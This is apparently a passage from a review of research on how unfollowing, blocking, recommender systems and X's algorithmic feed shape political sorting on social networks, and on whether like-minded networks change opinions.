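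Blocks are private on most platforms, but the social network Bluesky makes them public. Galbiati, Bono and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Blocking Whom?*, analysed 3.07 million blocks on Bluesky from June to August 2024. About 219,000 users, 9% of those in the data, made all of these blocks, and they blocked 14 accounts each on average.

Only about 5% of blocks involved two accounts that had interacted directly in the previous week, through a follow, like, repost or reply. Including pairs that had both interacted with the same third account raises the share to about 22%. An older follow without recent activity would not count as an interaction, so some of the other blocks may have ended real ties. But people apparently mostly blocked accounts they had little or no recent contact with, as in the Twitter experiments.

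Some accounts attract blocks from many people. Galbiati and colleagues tested how well various signals could separate real blocks from other pairs in which the potential blocker had recently interacted with the target. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, measures of shared contacts scored at most 0.58. The number of blocks the target had recently received from anybody scored 0.74, without any information about the blocker. Such an account might be abusive or merely controversial, or one political group might be blocking it together. The researchers did not measure political opinions, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

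A small minority of people block very large numbers of accounts. *User Blocking Considered Harmful?* (2018) covers 223,487 Twitter users who had used a web service to list the accounts they had blocked. The median user had blocked 15 accounts, but 3,770 users had blocked more than 1,000. People who look up their own block list probably block more than most.

### Sorting without knowing anyone's politics

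In the experiments, people knew which side the other person was on. Tokita, Guess and Tarnita (2021), in *Polarized information ecosystems can reorganize social networks via information cascades*, use a simulation to show that a network could sort by politics even if people didn't know each other's political identities. Each simulated person has one of two fixed identities and trusts the news outlet that matches it. In every round, both outlets report the same story and rate its importance between 0 and 1. A correlation γ sets how similar their ratings tend to be, from 1 (identical) to −1 (opposite).

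Each person also has a fixed threshold between 0 and 1. A few people check their outlet directly and react, for example with outrage, if its rating of the story's importance is above their threshold. Everyone else reacts if the share of their contacts who have reacted is above their own threshold. When the reactions stop spreading, one person who reacted checks their own outlet's rating. If the rating is not above their threshold, they have overreacted, and they drop a random contact who also reacted. A new tie then forms between two random people, so the total number of ties stays the same.

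Suppose Tomas, another invented user, has a threshold of 0.4 and 20 contacts, ten from each side. His outlet rates a story at 0.3, and the other side's outlet rates it at 0.8. If all his contacts read their own side's outlet and their thresholds are evenly spread, three of the ten on his side react, and so do eight of the ten on the other side. Together they are 55% of his contacts, which is above his threshold, so Tomas reacts too. He then sees that his own outlet's rating was below his threshold, and he drops one of the 11 contacts who reacted. The chance that this person is from the other side is 8/11, or about 73%.

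If the outlets had swapped ratings, 11 contacts would still have reacted, but most would have been from his own side. His outlet's rating of 0.8 would have justified his reaction, so he would have kept all his contacts. Tomas therefore loses contacts mainly over stories that excite the other side, although he only wants to avoid false alarms.

After three million rounds, the simulated networks had sorted by political identity unless the two outlets rated stories almost identically. It made little difference whether new ties joined random people or people who had reacted to the news in the same way. People with low thresholds, who react to almost anything, ended up connected mostly to their own side, while people with high thresholds kept more mixed contacts. Everyone overreacted less often but also missed more stories that their own outlet considered important. The model keeps political identities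 fixed, so this result concerns only segregation.

In a test on Twitter, Tokita and colleagues chose two news outlets with fairly similar coverage, CBS News and USA Today, and two with more slant, Vox and the Washington Examiner. For six weeks in August and September 2020, they monitored 1,000 followers of each outlet, choosing liberals for CBS News and Vox and conservatives for USA Today and the Washington Examiner, and recorded who unfollowed these 4,000 people. If politics made no difference, people from the opposite political side should have made up the same share of unfollowers as of all followers.

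Followers of the two slanted outlets lost opponents at a higher rate than this (P = 0.002), while followers of the other two did not (P = 0.45). The evidence for a difference between the two groups was weaker (P = 0.06, one-tailed). The four outlets ranked in the order the model predicts, which would happen by chance once in 24 times. Vox had the least typical coverage (estimated γ = 0.41), and its followers lost opponents at the highest rate. USA Today had the most typical coverage (estimated γ = 0.92), and its followers lost opponents at the lowest rate.

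The pattern fits the model, but it would also appear if people recognized opponents and deliberately unfollowed them. Followers of Vox or the Washington Examiner may post more openly partisan material than followers of USA Today, which would make their politics easier to spot. Tokita and colleagues also selected people by the outlets they followed and then observed who unfollowed those people, but in the model, unfollowing depends on the news source of the person who cuts the tie.

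### Measured rates and simulated ones

In the main runs by Sasahara and colleagues, a user with a discordant post on the screen unfollows somebody half the time (q = 0.5). None of the studies above measured q, because none counted how often users saw posts they disagreed with and did nothing. But the Korean data allow a rough estimate of how often users unfollow over political disagreement. If users followed about 70 accounts each and 7% of follows ended in 51 days, the average user dropped one account every ten days. If political disagreement explained three in 73 of these unfollows, as in the interviews, the average user dropped one account for that reason every 250 days or so.

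If someone read Twitter once a day and always saw a political post they disagreed with, this would mean a q of about 0.004. If they saw such a post only every tenth day, q would be about 0.04. Both values are far below 0.5, though the rewiring probability of 0.025 that Zhao and colleagues used lies between them.

In an appendix, Sasahara and colleagues give a different figure, 18.5%, which they describe as a lower bound on the probability of unfollowing. It is the share of users in a sample of 16,317 active Twitter users from spring 2020 who, on average, dropped more accounts than they added, for whatever reason, so it isn't comparable with q. In Sasahara and colleagues' model, a very low q would delay the formation of separate groups but not prevent it.

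How segregated a network becomes depends partly on how much faster people drop opponents than allies. Take two camps of equal size whose members replace dropped accounts at random, so that half the new ones come from the other camp. If ties between camps end h times as fast as ties within them, the share of ties between camps settles at 1/(1 + h):

| How much faster ties between camps end (h) | Ties between camps | Segregation index |
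|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 50% | 0 |
| 1.2 | 45% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.33 |
| 12 | 8% | 0.85 |

People are probably much less biased when they drop accounts they follow than when they block strangers, where they showed a 12-to-1 bias. Tokita and colleagues describe their estimated effect as small, and most of the reasons given in the Korean interviews had nothing to do with politics. If the bias were also 12 to 1 for accounts people already follow, unfollowing alone would produce a highly segregated network.

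Any sorting of this kind would also be slow. If every follow were equally likely to end, the average follow would last about two years at the 7% rate and more than three years at the rate in the 2012 data. But people are most likely to unfollow the accounts they added most recently, so part of the turnover is recently added follows that end while older ones remain.

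## Which accounts people start to follow, and how algorithms affect it

A user who follows a new account likely does so because they prefer people with similar politics, a people recommender suggested the account, or a feed algorithm showed them one of its posts. The new tie looks the same in all three cases, so researchers can't tell them apart from a snapshot of who follows whom. They have to change one of the three factors while holding the others constant.

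### Following back a stranger from the same party

Users who support the same party often have other things in common, and algorithms may suggest them to each other more often, so it is hard to tell whether shared partisanship itself leads them to connect. Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment* by randomly assigning 842 users who had retweeted MSNBC or Fox News to be followed by one of eight bot accounts that looked like people. The bots' profiles differed only in which party they supported and how strongly, with the stronger partisans adding a candidate's name to their own. The researchers then recorded which users followed back.

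In a Twitter experiment in which partisan bots followed users, the users were nearly three times as likely to follow back a bot that shared their party as one that supported the other party. The difference was 9.3 percentage points, which implies rates of roughly 14% and 5%. How strongly the bot supported its party made no significant difference, and Democrats and Republicans showed about the same preference for their own party. But Twitter stopped the bots from following more people after two days, well short of the planned 6,000 users. The confidence interval for the comparison between Democrats and Republicans runs from −7 to +10 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference between them.

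The bots also retweeted political posts from their own side. Some users may have followed back because they liked those posts, rather than because they wanted to connect with a fellow Democrat or Republican. Either way, the network becomes more sorted.

People seem both to seek out allies and to avoid opponents. In the later experiment by Martel and colleagues, people were about 5 percentage points more likely to follow back an ally than a neutral bot, and about 7.5 points less likely to follow back an opponent.

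A preference of three to one can sort a network quite strongly. If the members of two equally large camps drop contacts at random, meet candidates at random and accept three times as many from their own camp, 75% of ties end up within camps. If 80% of the candidates are friends of friends, as in the example based on the model by Asikainen and colleagues, the share settles at about 91%. Both figures assume that people choose all their contacts the way they decide whether to follow back a political stranger. That is unlikely, because someone who follows a football club or a weather service probably isn't thinking about political parties.

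### What changed when Twitter began to suggest accounts

Twitter introduced its "Who to Follow" suggestions on 30 July 2010 and rolled them out to all users within about a week. In *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, Su, Sharma and Goel (2016) compared the four weeks before the rollout with the four weeks after. New follows rose 22%, from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day. Twitter released no other major product at the time, and the increase remained after the researchers adjusted for user growth.

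Nearly one in five new follows in those weeks was therefore due to the recommender, although people might have found some of the accounts later without it. The comparison also leaves out short-lived ties, because the data come from a snapshot taken a year later. Su's *Recommendation systems on social networks* (2018) describes a separate randomized experiment in which changes to "Who to Follow" "drastically influenced" individual users' networks. By 2013, according to Gupta and colleagues, the service was creating millions of connections a day.

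Popular accounts gained the most. Those with at least 100,000 followers gained new followers about 50% faster than before, while most smaller accounts gained them about 15% faster. The main reason was not that Twitter suggested celebrities to everybody.

Su and colleagues prove that in a network with random ties, a friend-of-a-friend recommender suggests accounts almost exactly in proportion to their follower counts. The recommender takes two random steps from the user, and the second step is about equally likely to go along any follow in the network. If 10,000 of a network's million follows lead to one account, that account gets about 1% of the suggestions. Records from October 2015 roughly fit this rule, except that the most popular accounts received somewhat fewer suggestions per follower than others.

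If the recommender suggested accounts in proportion to their followers, it would add the same percentage to every account's follower count each day. Before the rollout, accounts with over a million followers grew by about 0.1% a day, and those with 100 to 1,000 followers by about 0.3%. If the recommender added 0.05 percentage points to both rates, growth would speed up by half for the popular accounts and by a sixth for the others, which is close to what happened. Users were also more than three times as likely as average to accept a suggestion for one of the most popular accounts.

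The recommender changed triadic closure only slightly. The share of new follows that completed at least one triangle rose from 72% before the rollout to 75% afterwards. But the typical new follow became more embedded, with the median number of triangles completed rising from five to seven.

Models disagree about the effect of suggesting friends of friends. Abebe and colleagues found that it leaves a network less integrated than suggesting strangers does. But before Twitter introduced its recommender, users already mostly followed accounts near their existing contacts rather than strangers, so the suggestions strengthened an existing tendency.

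People also seem to respond well to suggestions based on existing ties. In *Who Should I Follow?*, Brzozowski and Romero offered users of a social network new people to follow. Some suggestions that would complete a pattern of ties did significantly better than suggestions based on behavioural or other similarities. Having followers in common worked surprisingly well as a basis for suggestions.

Early effects of a recommender may not last, however. In simulations from *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023), friend-of-a-friend suggestions could make the number of ties per person more equal at first and much more unequal later. Some effects continued after the suggestions stopped, because the ties they had created influenced which ties formed next. A comparison of the four weeks before and after a rollout can't detect such effects.

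Su and colleagues had no data on opinions. A shift towards popular accounts could give people from different camps more shared contacts if those accounts belong to singers, or fewer if they belong to party leaders.

### Suggested accounts and retweeted accounts

Duskin and colleagues did look at politics in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*. Before the 2022 American midterm elections, they created 20 Twitter accounts, each of which started by following one Senate candidate. Ten accounts then logged on twice a day and followed everyone "Who to Follow" suggested on the home page, usually four to six accounts at a time. The other ten ignored the suggestions. Twice a day, they followed six accounts retweeted by accounts they already followed, choosing at random but favouring those with more retweets. The researchers call this social endorsement, and it closely resembles the repost rule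 in Sasahara's model.

The accounts kept following others for three to eight weeks, until they followed about as many accounts as a typical real follower of the same candidate. For comparison, the researchers collected the follow lists of 928 such followers. They classified an account as left-leaning or right-leaning if at least 80% of its election-related retweets came from influential accounts on one side. They classified all others as neutral, including those that never retweeted anything political.

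| First account followed | How the network grew | Followed accounts on the candidate's side | Density of ties among followed accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic candidate | Recommendations | 41% | 0.18 |
| Democratic candidate | Retweets | 51% | 0.07 |
| Democratic candidate | Choices of real followers | 47% | not measured |
| Republican candidate | Recommendations | 20% | 0.19 |
| Republican candidate | Retweets | 79% | 0.13 |
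| Republican candidate | Choices of real followers | 43% | not measured |

The recommender relies on shared contacts and, as expected, produced tightly connected groups. Their structure resembled that of echo chambers, but they were the least politically homogeneous of the networks. Retweets had the opposite effect, especially for accounts that began with a Republican. A politician's retweets mostly come from allies, who retweet other allies, so an account that follows these retweets from one person to the next can stay on one political side for a long time.

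Lower homogeneity does not necessarily mean more contact with opponents. Duskin and colleagues report an index that compares ties outside the candidate's side with ties inside it, and they interpret high values as more cross-party ties. The index is 0.61 for the Republican accounts that used recommendations. That is about the share of all other accounts (80%) minus the share of right-leaning accounts (20%), so the index apparently counts neutral accounts as cross-party.

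Many of those neutral accounts may have had nothing to do with politics. The typical account followed through the recommender had hundreds of thousands of followers, compared with 20,000 to 30,000 for those found through retweets. This fits the advantage for popular accounts in 2010. A recommender that suggests famous musicians and athletes would make a network less partisan without adding any political opponents. However, two of the accounts that began with a Republican ended up following more left-leaning than right-leaning accounts.

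The audit is small, with five networks in each group except one, which had four because Twitter suspended an account. Each network grew from a single follow, so a few chance suggestions at the start could have set its direction. The accounts also never liked or replied to anything and accepted whatever Twitter suggested. Real users choose among suggestions, and if they prefer co-partisans as strongly as in the follow-back experiment, their next suggestions will come from a more partisan part of the network. Real followers' lists fell between the two kinds of artificial network, which is consistent with people using both sources selectively.

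Mosleh and colleagues suggested that algorithms might need to counteract people's preference for co-partisans. Twitter's recommender seems to have done some of this in 2022, whether or not anyone intended it. By contrast, the recommender in Sasahara's model made echo chambers form faster because it selected people by opinion, so the model's results are a poor guide to what Twitter's suggestions did.

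### Seven weeks with X's algorithmic feed

People can also discover accounts in the feed itself. In 2023, X users could choose between the chronological Following feed and the algorithmic For you feed, which also reordered posts and hid some. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used this choice to run an experiment without X's cooperation.

The researchers recruited active users in the United States through the polling company YouGov and asked which feed they used. The algorithmic feed was the default, and 76% were using it. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time.

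The researchers in effect ran two experiments. One compared people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one with people who stayed on the chronological feed. The other compared people who switched the algorithm off with people who kept it.

Some participants also installed a browser extension that captured the first 100 posts they would see in each feed. The researchers used a language model to classify the posts and the accounts behind them:

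| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| From liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm favoured posts that many people had engaged with. The average post in the algorithmic feed had about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological one. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones, but liberal posts were still about twice as common in both feeds, partly because 46% of participants were Democrats and only 21% were Republicans.

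### Whom the participants followed afterwards

After the experiment, the researchers collected the follow lists of 2,387 participants who had agreed to share their account names. Only 556 of them had started on the chronological feed. In this group, the rate of following conservative accounts was 11.7% among those who switched to the algorithm and 8.0% among those who stayed, a difference of 3.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.0).

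These figures are probably the average share of conservative accounts among those a participant followed, although Gauthier and colleagues describe them as the percentage of participants who followed any conservative account. With so few people, a difference between 8.0% and 11.7% of participants would have a P value of about 0.14, but the paper reports 0.025. One of the charts also labels the outcome as a share. If the figures are average shares, someone who followed 100 accounts would have had about 12 conservative ones after using the algorithm, instead of 8.

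Conservative political activists account for much of the change. The algorithm had no significant effect on how many liberal accounts or news outlets people followed. Three of the ten measures of followed accounts rose significantly (conservative accounts, political activists and conservative activists), but a conservative activist counts towards all three, so these results are closer to one finding than to three separate ones.

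More exposure doesn't fully explain why only conservative accounts gained followers. The algorithm raised the share of posts from liberal and conservative activists by about 3 percentage points each, yet people didn't follow more liberal activists. Perhaps they already followed the liberal activists they liked. The relative increase was also larger for conservative activists, at about a third, than for liberal activists, at about a quarter.

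The researchers collected the lists only once, so they inferred new follows from the difference between the groups. They can't tell when participants followed an account or whether they found it in the feed. People who switched to the algorithm were also less likely to cut back their use of X, and people who spend more time on a platform have more chances to accept its suggestions of whom to follow. The experiment shows that the algorithmic feed changed whom people followed, but some of the effect may have been indirect.

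After the seven weeks, Gauthier and colleagues compared the two groups' chronological feeds to see how the new follows had changed them. A chronological feed shows only followed accounts, so the algorithm could affect it only by changing whom people followed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher in the feeds of those who had used the algorithm, an increase of 60%. The groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

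The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5 points. Only 599 participants ran the extension at the end. If a quarter of them started on the chronological feed, as in the whole sample, the comparison has about 75 people in each group.

### Why switching the algorithm off changed so little

Among people who had used the algorithm before the experiment, those who switched it off and those who kept it had almost the same follow lists. Conservative accounts made up about 10% of the lists in both groups. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that people keep following accounts they discovered through the algorithm, so its influence continues after they switch it off. They suggest this helps explain why an earlier experiment that switched off the feed algorithms on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects.

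Follow lists change slowly. In the Korean Twitter data from 2010, only about 7% of follows ended within 51 days, almost exactly the length of this experiment. Even if people who switched off the algorithm had lost interest in accounts it had shown them, they would still have been following most of those accounts.

But the researchers inferred this persistence by comparing two different groups of people, since nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The chronological users had chosen a non-default setting. They were slightly older and better educated than the others, and they used X more for news. When the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such traits, the asymmetry remained. Still, people who like to control what they see might both choose a chronological feed and react more strongly when they lose it. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge they can't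 rule this out.

The figure for following conservative accounts was about 10% among long-term users of the algorithm and 11.7% among people who had switched to it seven weeks earlier. This is a little surprising, because long-term users should follow more of these accounts if the algorithm kept adding them over the years. The difference is well within the margin of error, and the groups weren't alike to begin with, but it is still a reason not to multiply the seven-week effect by the number of years someone has spent on X.

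### A shift to one side is not the same as growing homogeneity

If everyone follows a larger share of conservative accounts, conservatives' networks become more like-minded and liberals' become more mixed. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican each follow 100 political accounts. The Democrat starts with 5 conservative accounts and the Republican with 52, and each replaces four liberal accounts with conservative ones. The Democrat's share of like-minded accounts falls from 95% to 91% and the Republican's rises from 52% to 56%, so average homogeneity doesn't change.

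The algorithmic feed showed a larger share of conservative political posts than the chronological feed, both to Democrats (9.3% compared with 5.4%) and to Republicans and independents (54.2% compared with 52.4%). This made Democrats' feeds slightly more mixed. However, the algorithm promoted activists from the user's own side more strongly in both groups. The results for follow lists don't distinguish between the parties, so they can't show whether ties became more homogeneous.

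People's opinions shifted in the same direction as their choice of accounts to follow. Those who switched to the algorithm gave conservative policy priorities more weight than those who stayed on the chronological feed did. They were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions.

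Neither switch changed party identification or affective polarization. Disagreement on issues may have grown, since the rightward shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. The sample was too small to test this reliably.

*Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026) collected reactions from four researchers who had not taken part in the study. All four considered it rigorous but warned against applying its findings to other countries, platforms or periods. Celia Díaz Catalán, of the Complutense University of Madrid, pointed out that X changes its algorithm constantly. She added that the study included only people who already used X often, so it can't show how the algorithm affects newcomers. Newcomers follow few accounts, and the first ones they discover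 could shape later suggestions more than they would for an established user.

Walter Quattrociocchi, who heads a data science laboratory at Sapienza University of Rome, argued that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which in this case was more conservative content. On this view, the same algorithm could move people to the left in another country. The large difference in likes between the two feeds supports his claim that the algorithm promotes engaging content. But the experiment didn't test why conservative posts benefited more, and engagement alone doesn't explain why people followed more conservative activists but not more liberal ones.

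### Posts that contradict what users value

A later study of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compares the accounts people choose with the posts the algorithm adds. The researchers asked 715 American users about their personal values, such as tolerance or tradition, and used a browser extension to collect posts from both of their feeds in September and October 2024. Gault (2026) reports in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* that posts from followed accounts reflected the users' values, while the algorithm tended to amplify posts that conflicted with them.

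The researchers trace this to replies. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to posts that annoy them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet the algorithm appeared to learn more from them than from more common reactions. Someone who argues with a post may therefore see more posts like it. The mismatch was greater for Democrats, and Epstein told Gault that the reason was unclear. There might be more right-wing content on X, or Democrats might be more inclined to reply to posts they dislike.

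In an article for Stuff, the researchers wrote that the algorithm was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe. Such posts probably appeal more to conservatives, so this fits the conservative tilt that Gauthier and colleagues found a year earlier. But a post about tradition isn't necessarily partisan, and the study observed users without changing their feeds. It also didn't track whom they then followed. The follow-back experiments suggest that people usually don't follow opponents, though they might follow some of the accounts that annoy them.

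X's feed may have changed since. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *斯坦福大学研究* that Nikita Bier, a former head of product at X, said the platform had adjusted its algorithm and cut recommendations of enraging posts by an order of magnitude.

### What a follow is worth

In a chronological feed, following an account guarantees that its posts will appear. If Ines followed 200 accounts that all posted equally often, replacing one of them would change 0.5% of her feed. If half the posts in her feed came from accounts she didn't follow, the same swap would directly change 0.25%. On Facebook, where friends' posts make up about a fifth of what Americans see, replacing one of 200 friends would change 0.1%.

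The algorithm can also show people more from some accounts they follow and less from others. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, news organizations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but 11.3% in the algorithmic one. The extension captured both feeds for the same person at about the same time, so the drop didn't come from people following fewer news organizations.

Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You* lists following an account among the kinds of engagement that X's algorithm tries to predict, along with reading time, reposts and especially replies. If a user follows one activist, the algorithm may also show posts from similar activists whom the user doesn't follow, which a chronological feed can't do. The share of the feed that comes from a newly followed account therefore understates the effect of following it, though by how much is unknown.

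A recommended post passes through the feed once, while a follow may last for years and still affects what the user sees if they return to a chronological feed. In a poll described in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones. The heaviest users were the most likely to prefer an algorithmic feed, in which their own follows count for less, with 44% choosing it and 38% choosing a chronological one.

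This weakens the link between ties and influence that most of the models depend on. In Sasahara's model, Ines stops seeing an opinion once she has unfollowed everyone who holds it. On X, she could unfollow every opponent of the road charge, then reply angrily to a recommended post against it and see more such posts the next day. The accounts she follows would look like an echo chamber even though her feed still contained opposing views.

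## Whether a more like-minded network changes opinions

Swapping the accounts she follows can surround Ines with people who agree with her, but the loop continues only if those people then change her opinion, or she changes theirs. To look for such influence, some researchers track people and their contacts over time and try to work out who changed whose opinion. Others run experiments that change what a random selection of people see.

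### Why it isn't enough to watch people change

Suppose Ines and Yusuf met at a cycling club and follow each other. Yusuf begins to post in favour of the road charge in March, and Ines comes to support it in April. His posts may have persuaded her. Or perhaps the city announced in February that the charge would pay for cycle lanes, which both of them liked, and Yusuf heard the news first. A researcher who knows about their tie and their opinions, but not about the cycling, would see the same sequence in both cases.

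Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that this problem is general. Suppose a trait that researchers don't observe affects both whom people connect with and how their opinions develop. Yusuf's past opinion is then a clue to his trait. Because connected people tend to share the trait, it is also a clue to Ines's trait, and so to her next opinion. His past opinion therefore helps predict her next one even if he has no influence on her, and even after researchers control for her own earlier opinion.

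Some researchers have tried to get around this by looking at one-way ties. If Ines names Yusuf as a friend but he doesn't name her, influence should run mainly from him to her, whereas a shared trait might be expected to link them equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas tested this on 400 simulated people who had a hidden trait and never influenced each other. Each person named one friend, preferably someone near the middle of the trait's range. The two directions still gave different estimates, and the difference had the same sign in about 77% of 5,000 runs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

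Influence can also be mistaken for the effect of a shared trait. In another of their simulations, people start with random choices and then copy their contacts, most of whom share a visible trait with them. After a while the trait predicts the choice, although it has no effect on what people choose. If cyclists mostly follow cyclists, support for the road charge could spread among them by copying, and a survey would seem to show that cycling makes people support the charge.

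The error can be large. Aral and colleagues (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, studied how a mobile service spread among 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger. They compared users whose contacts had adopted the service with otherwise similar users whose contacts had not, and concluded that earlier methods greatly overestimated influence. Shalizi and Thomas object that the comparison covers only the 46 characteristics in the data. The effect of any other shared trait would still count as influence, so even the corrected estimate could be too high.

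Connected people also tend to share surroundings. Two neighbours might both turn against the road charge because the city closed their bus route. Researchers can rarely measure all such shared influences, according to *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017), because that would take extremely rich and expensive data.

### How actor-oriented models separate selection from influence

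Researchers use actor-oriented models to try to reconstruct the order in which people's ties and behavior changed. They often study teenagers, using two or more surveys that record everyone's friendships and habits. If two friends both drink at the second survey, they may already have been drinkers when they became friends, which points to selection, or one may have started afterward, which points to influence. Surveys are often months apart, so the model simulates what happened between them.

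The simulation starts from the first survey. As *Teen Alcohol Use and Social Networks* describes, it breaks the change between surveys into small steps, and at each step one randomly chosen teenager can change either one tie or their drinking. Rate parameters set how many of these opportunities occur. The teenager's choice depends on a set of weights, including one for the tendency to choose friends with similar drinking habits (selection) and one for the tendency to drink as their friends do (influence). Other weights can cover tendencies such as befriending friends of friends.

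In the standard version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to its score. If similar drinking habits add 0.5 to a candidate's score, a teenager is about 1.65 (e^0.5) times as likely to choose that candidate as an otherwise identical candidate with different habits.

The computer runs the simulation many times and adjusts the weights until the results match the real second survey on average. Selection and influence operate in the same simulation, so the procedure estimates each while controlling for the other, as *Friendship Selection and Influence Processes for Physical Aggression and Prosociality* points out.

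Lewis, Gonzalez and Kaufman applied this approach to Facebook in *Social Selection and Peer Influence in an Online Social Network* (2012). They followed a cohort of students at one college for four years and recorded their friendships and tastes in music, films and books. According to the science news site EarthSky, students who shared certain tastes in music and films were more likely to become friends, but tastes very rarely spread between friends. In a press release reposted by TherapyToronto (2011), Lewis called the method "basically the first tool" that could adequately separate the two processes.

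Shalizi and Thomas are less confident. They note that such models need strong assumptions about the form of the relationships, and assume that the recorded traits capture everything that affects both ties and behaviour. *Friendship Context Matters* describes a further assumption, that people decide by themselves whom to name as a friend. This assumption fits following someone on X better than Facebook friendship, which needs the other person's consent.

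A hidden trait could conceal real influence as well as exaggerate it, so the small estimate from Facebook may be too low. In the simulation of 400 people, the false effect was negative in 80% of runs, as if people were moving away from their friends. Favourite films are also a poor substitute for political opinions, because students may fill in a profile once and forget about it, and few of them argue about films every day.

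### Experiments that changed people's sources

Random assignment avoids the problem of hidden traits, because researchers choose at random who sees what. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a random subset $11 to follow a bot for a month. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media and campaign groups on the other political side. Participants didn't know this about the bot when they agreed to follow it.

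Neither Republicans nor Democrats moved towards the views that the bots passed on. Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than other Republicans on a seven-point scale of policy opinions (P = 0.008). Democrats who received it became 0.02 points more liberal, which is indistinguishable from no change.

Bail and colleagues also report an effect of 0.60 points for Republicans who correctly answered every weekly question about the bot's messages. This estimate rests on largely the same evidence as the average effect of 0.12 points across all 316 Republicans in the treatment group, so it adds little support for the idea that close reading had a much stronger effect. Only 53 of the 316 answered every question correctly, and the method attributes the whole group's effect to them. If the offer had no effect on the rest, an average of 0.12 points across 316 people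 is equivalent to about 0.7 points for each of the 53. The 0.12 figure is safer because it doesn't require that assumption.

The bounded-confidence rule predicts that people ignore posts far from their own opinion. This fits the Democrats but not the Republicans, who may have reacted against opposing views, as some of the simulated people in the work by Santos and colleagues do. Bail and colleagues could not rule out other explanations, such as the extra politics in people's timelines or a dislike of elites.

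In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets and let them choose whether to read the posts. The offers changed which news sites people visited. Those who received news from the other side became less negative about the opposing party, but Levy found no evidence that the outlets' slant changed political opinions.

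Facebook's algorithm weakened this treatment. It was less likely to show people posts from an outlet they had subscribed to if the outlet disagreed with their politics. For example, a liberal who subscribed to MSNBC would see more of its posts than a liberal who subscribed to Fox News would see of Fox's, according to the American Economic Association. A new tie to the other side may therefore have less effect than a new tie to one's own, because the platform shows fewer posts from it.

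### Three months with fewer like-minded posts

Bail and Levy could add opposing sources, but a direct test of the loop would change how like-minded a user's feed is. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test, run with Meta's cooperation and 23,377 participants. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the presidential election, Facebook ranked all posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen treatment group. These sources supplied 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group.

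Nyhan and colleagues found no detectable change in any of eight attitude measures, including affective polarization, ideological extremity, opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction.

That limit is tight, but some of the other experiments found effects of about this size. The Republicans in Bail's experiment moved by 0.11 standard deviations, and seven weeks of X's algorithmic feed moved opinions in a conservative direction by 0.12. So the Facebook result rules out a large effect over three months, but not one as small as Bail's.

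The treatment also changed less political content than the drop from 53.7% to 36.2% suggests. Among American adults on Facebook, political posts made up 6.9% of the median user's feed, and 55% of those the median user saw came from like-minded sources. Multiplying the two suggests that like-minded political posts made up nearly 4% of the feed. Cutting these by a third would remove just over one post in every hundred. Nyhan and colleagues deliberately included nonpolitical posts because these can also signal which side someone is on, but such posts probably do little to change political opinions.

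Most of the replacement posts came from sources that were neither like-minded nor opposed, and posts from opponents increased only modestly. Participants were also more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw, so they may have paid more attention to each one.

### Experiments that removed hostile or hyperpartisan material

In *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity*, Rathje and colleagues ran two field experiments, with 494 and 1,133 participants, in which they gave some Twitter users an incentive to unfollow hyperpartisan influencers. Those users' feelings towards the opposing party were 23.5% better than the control group's, and the effect lasted at least six months.

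This experiment is the closest of them to rewiring because its participants cut real ties. But its result is a percentage, which is hard to compare with the other results. On a feeling scale from 0 to 100, an improvement of 23.5% would be 4.7 points if the control group averaged 20, but 2.4 points if it averaged 10. The six months also don't necessarily show that a brief treatment had a lasting effect, because anyone who didn't follow the influencers again went all that time without their posts.

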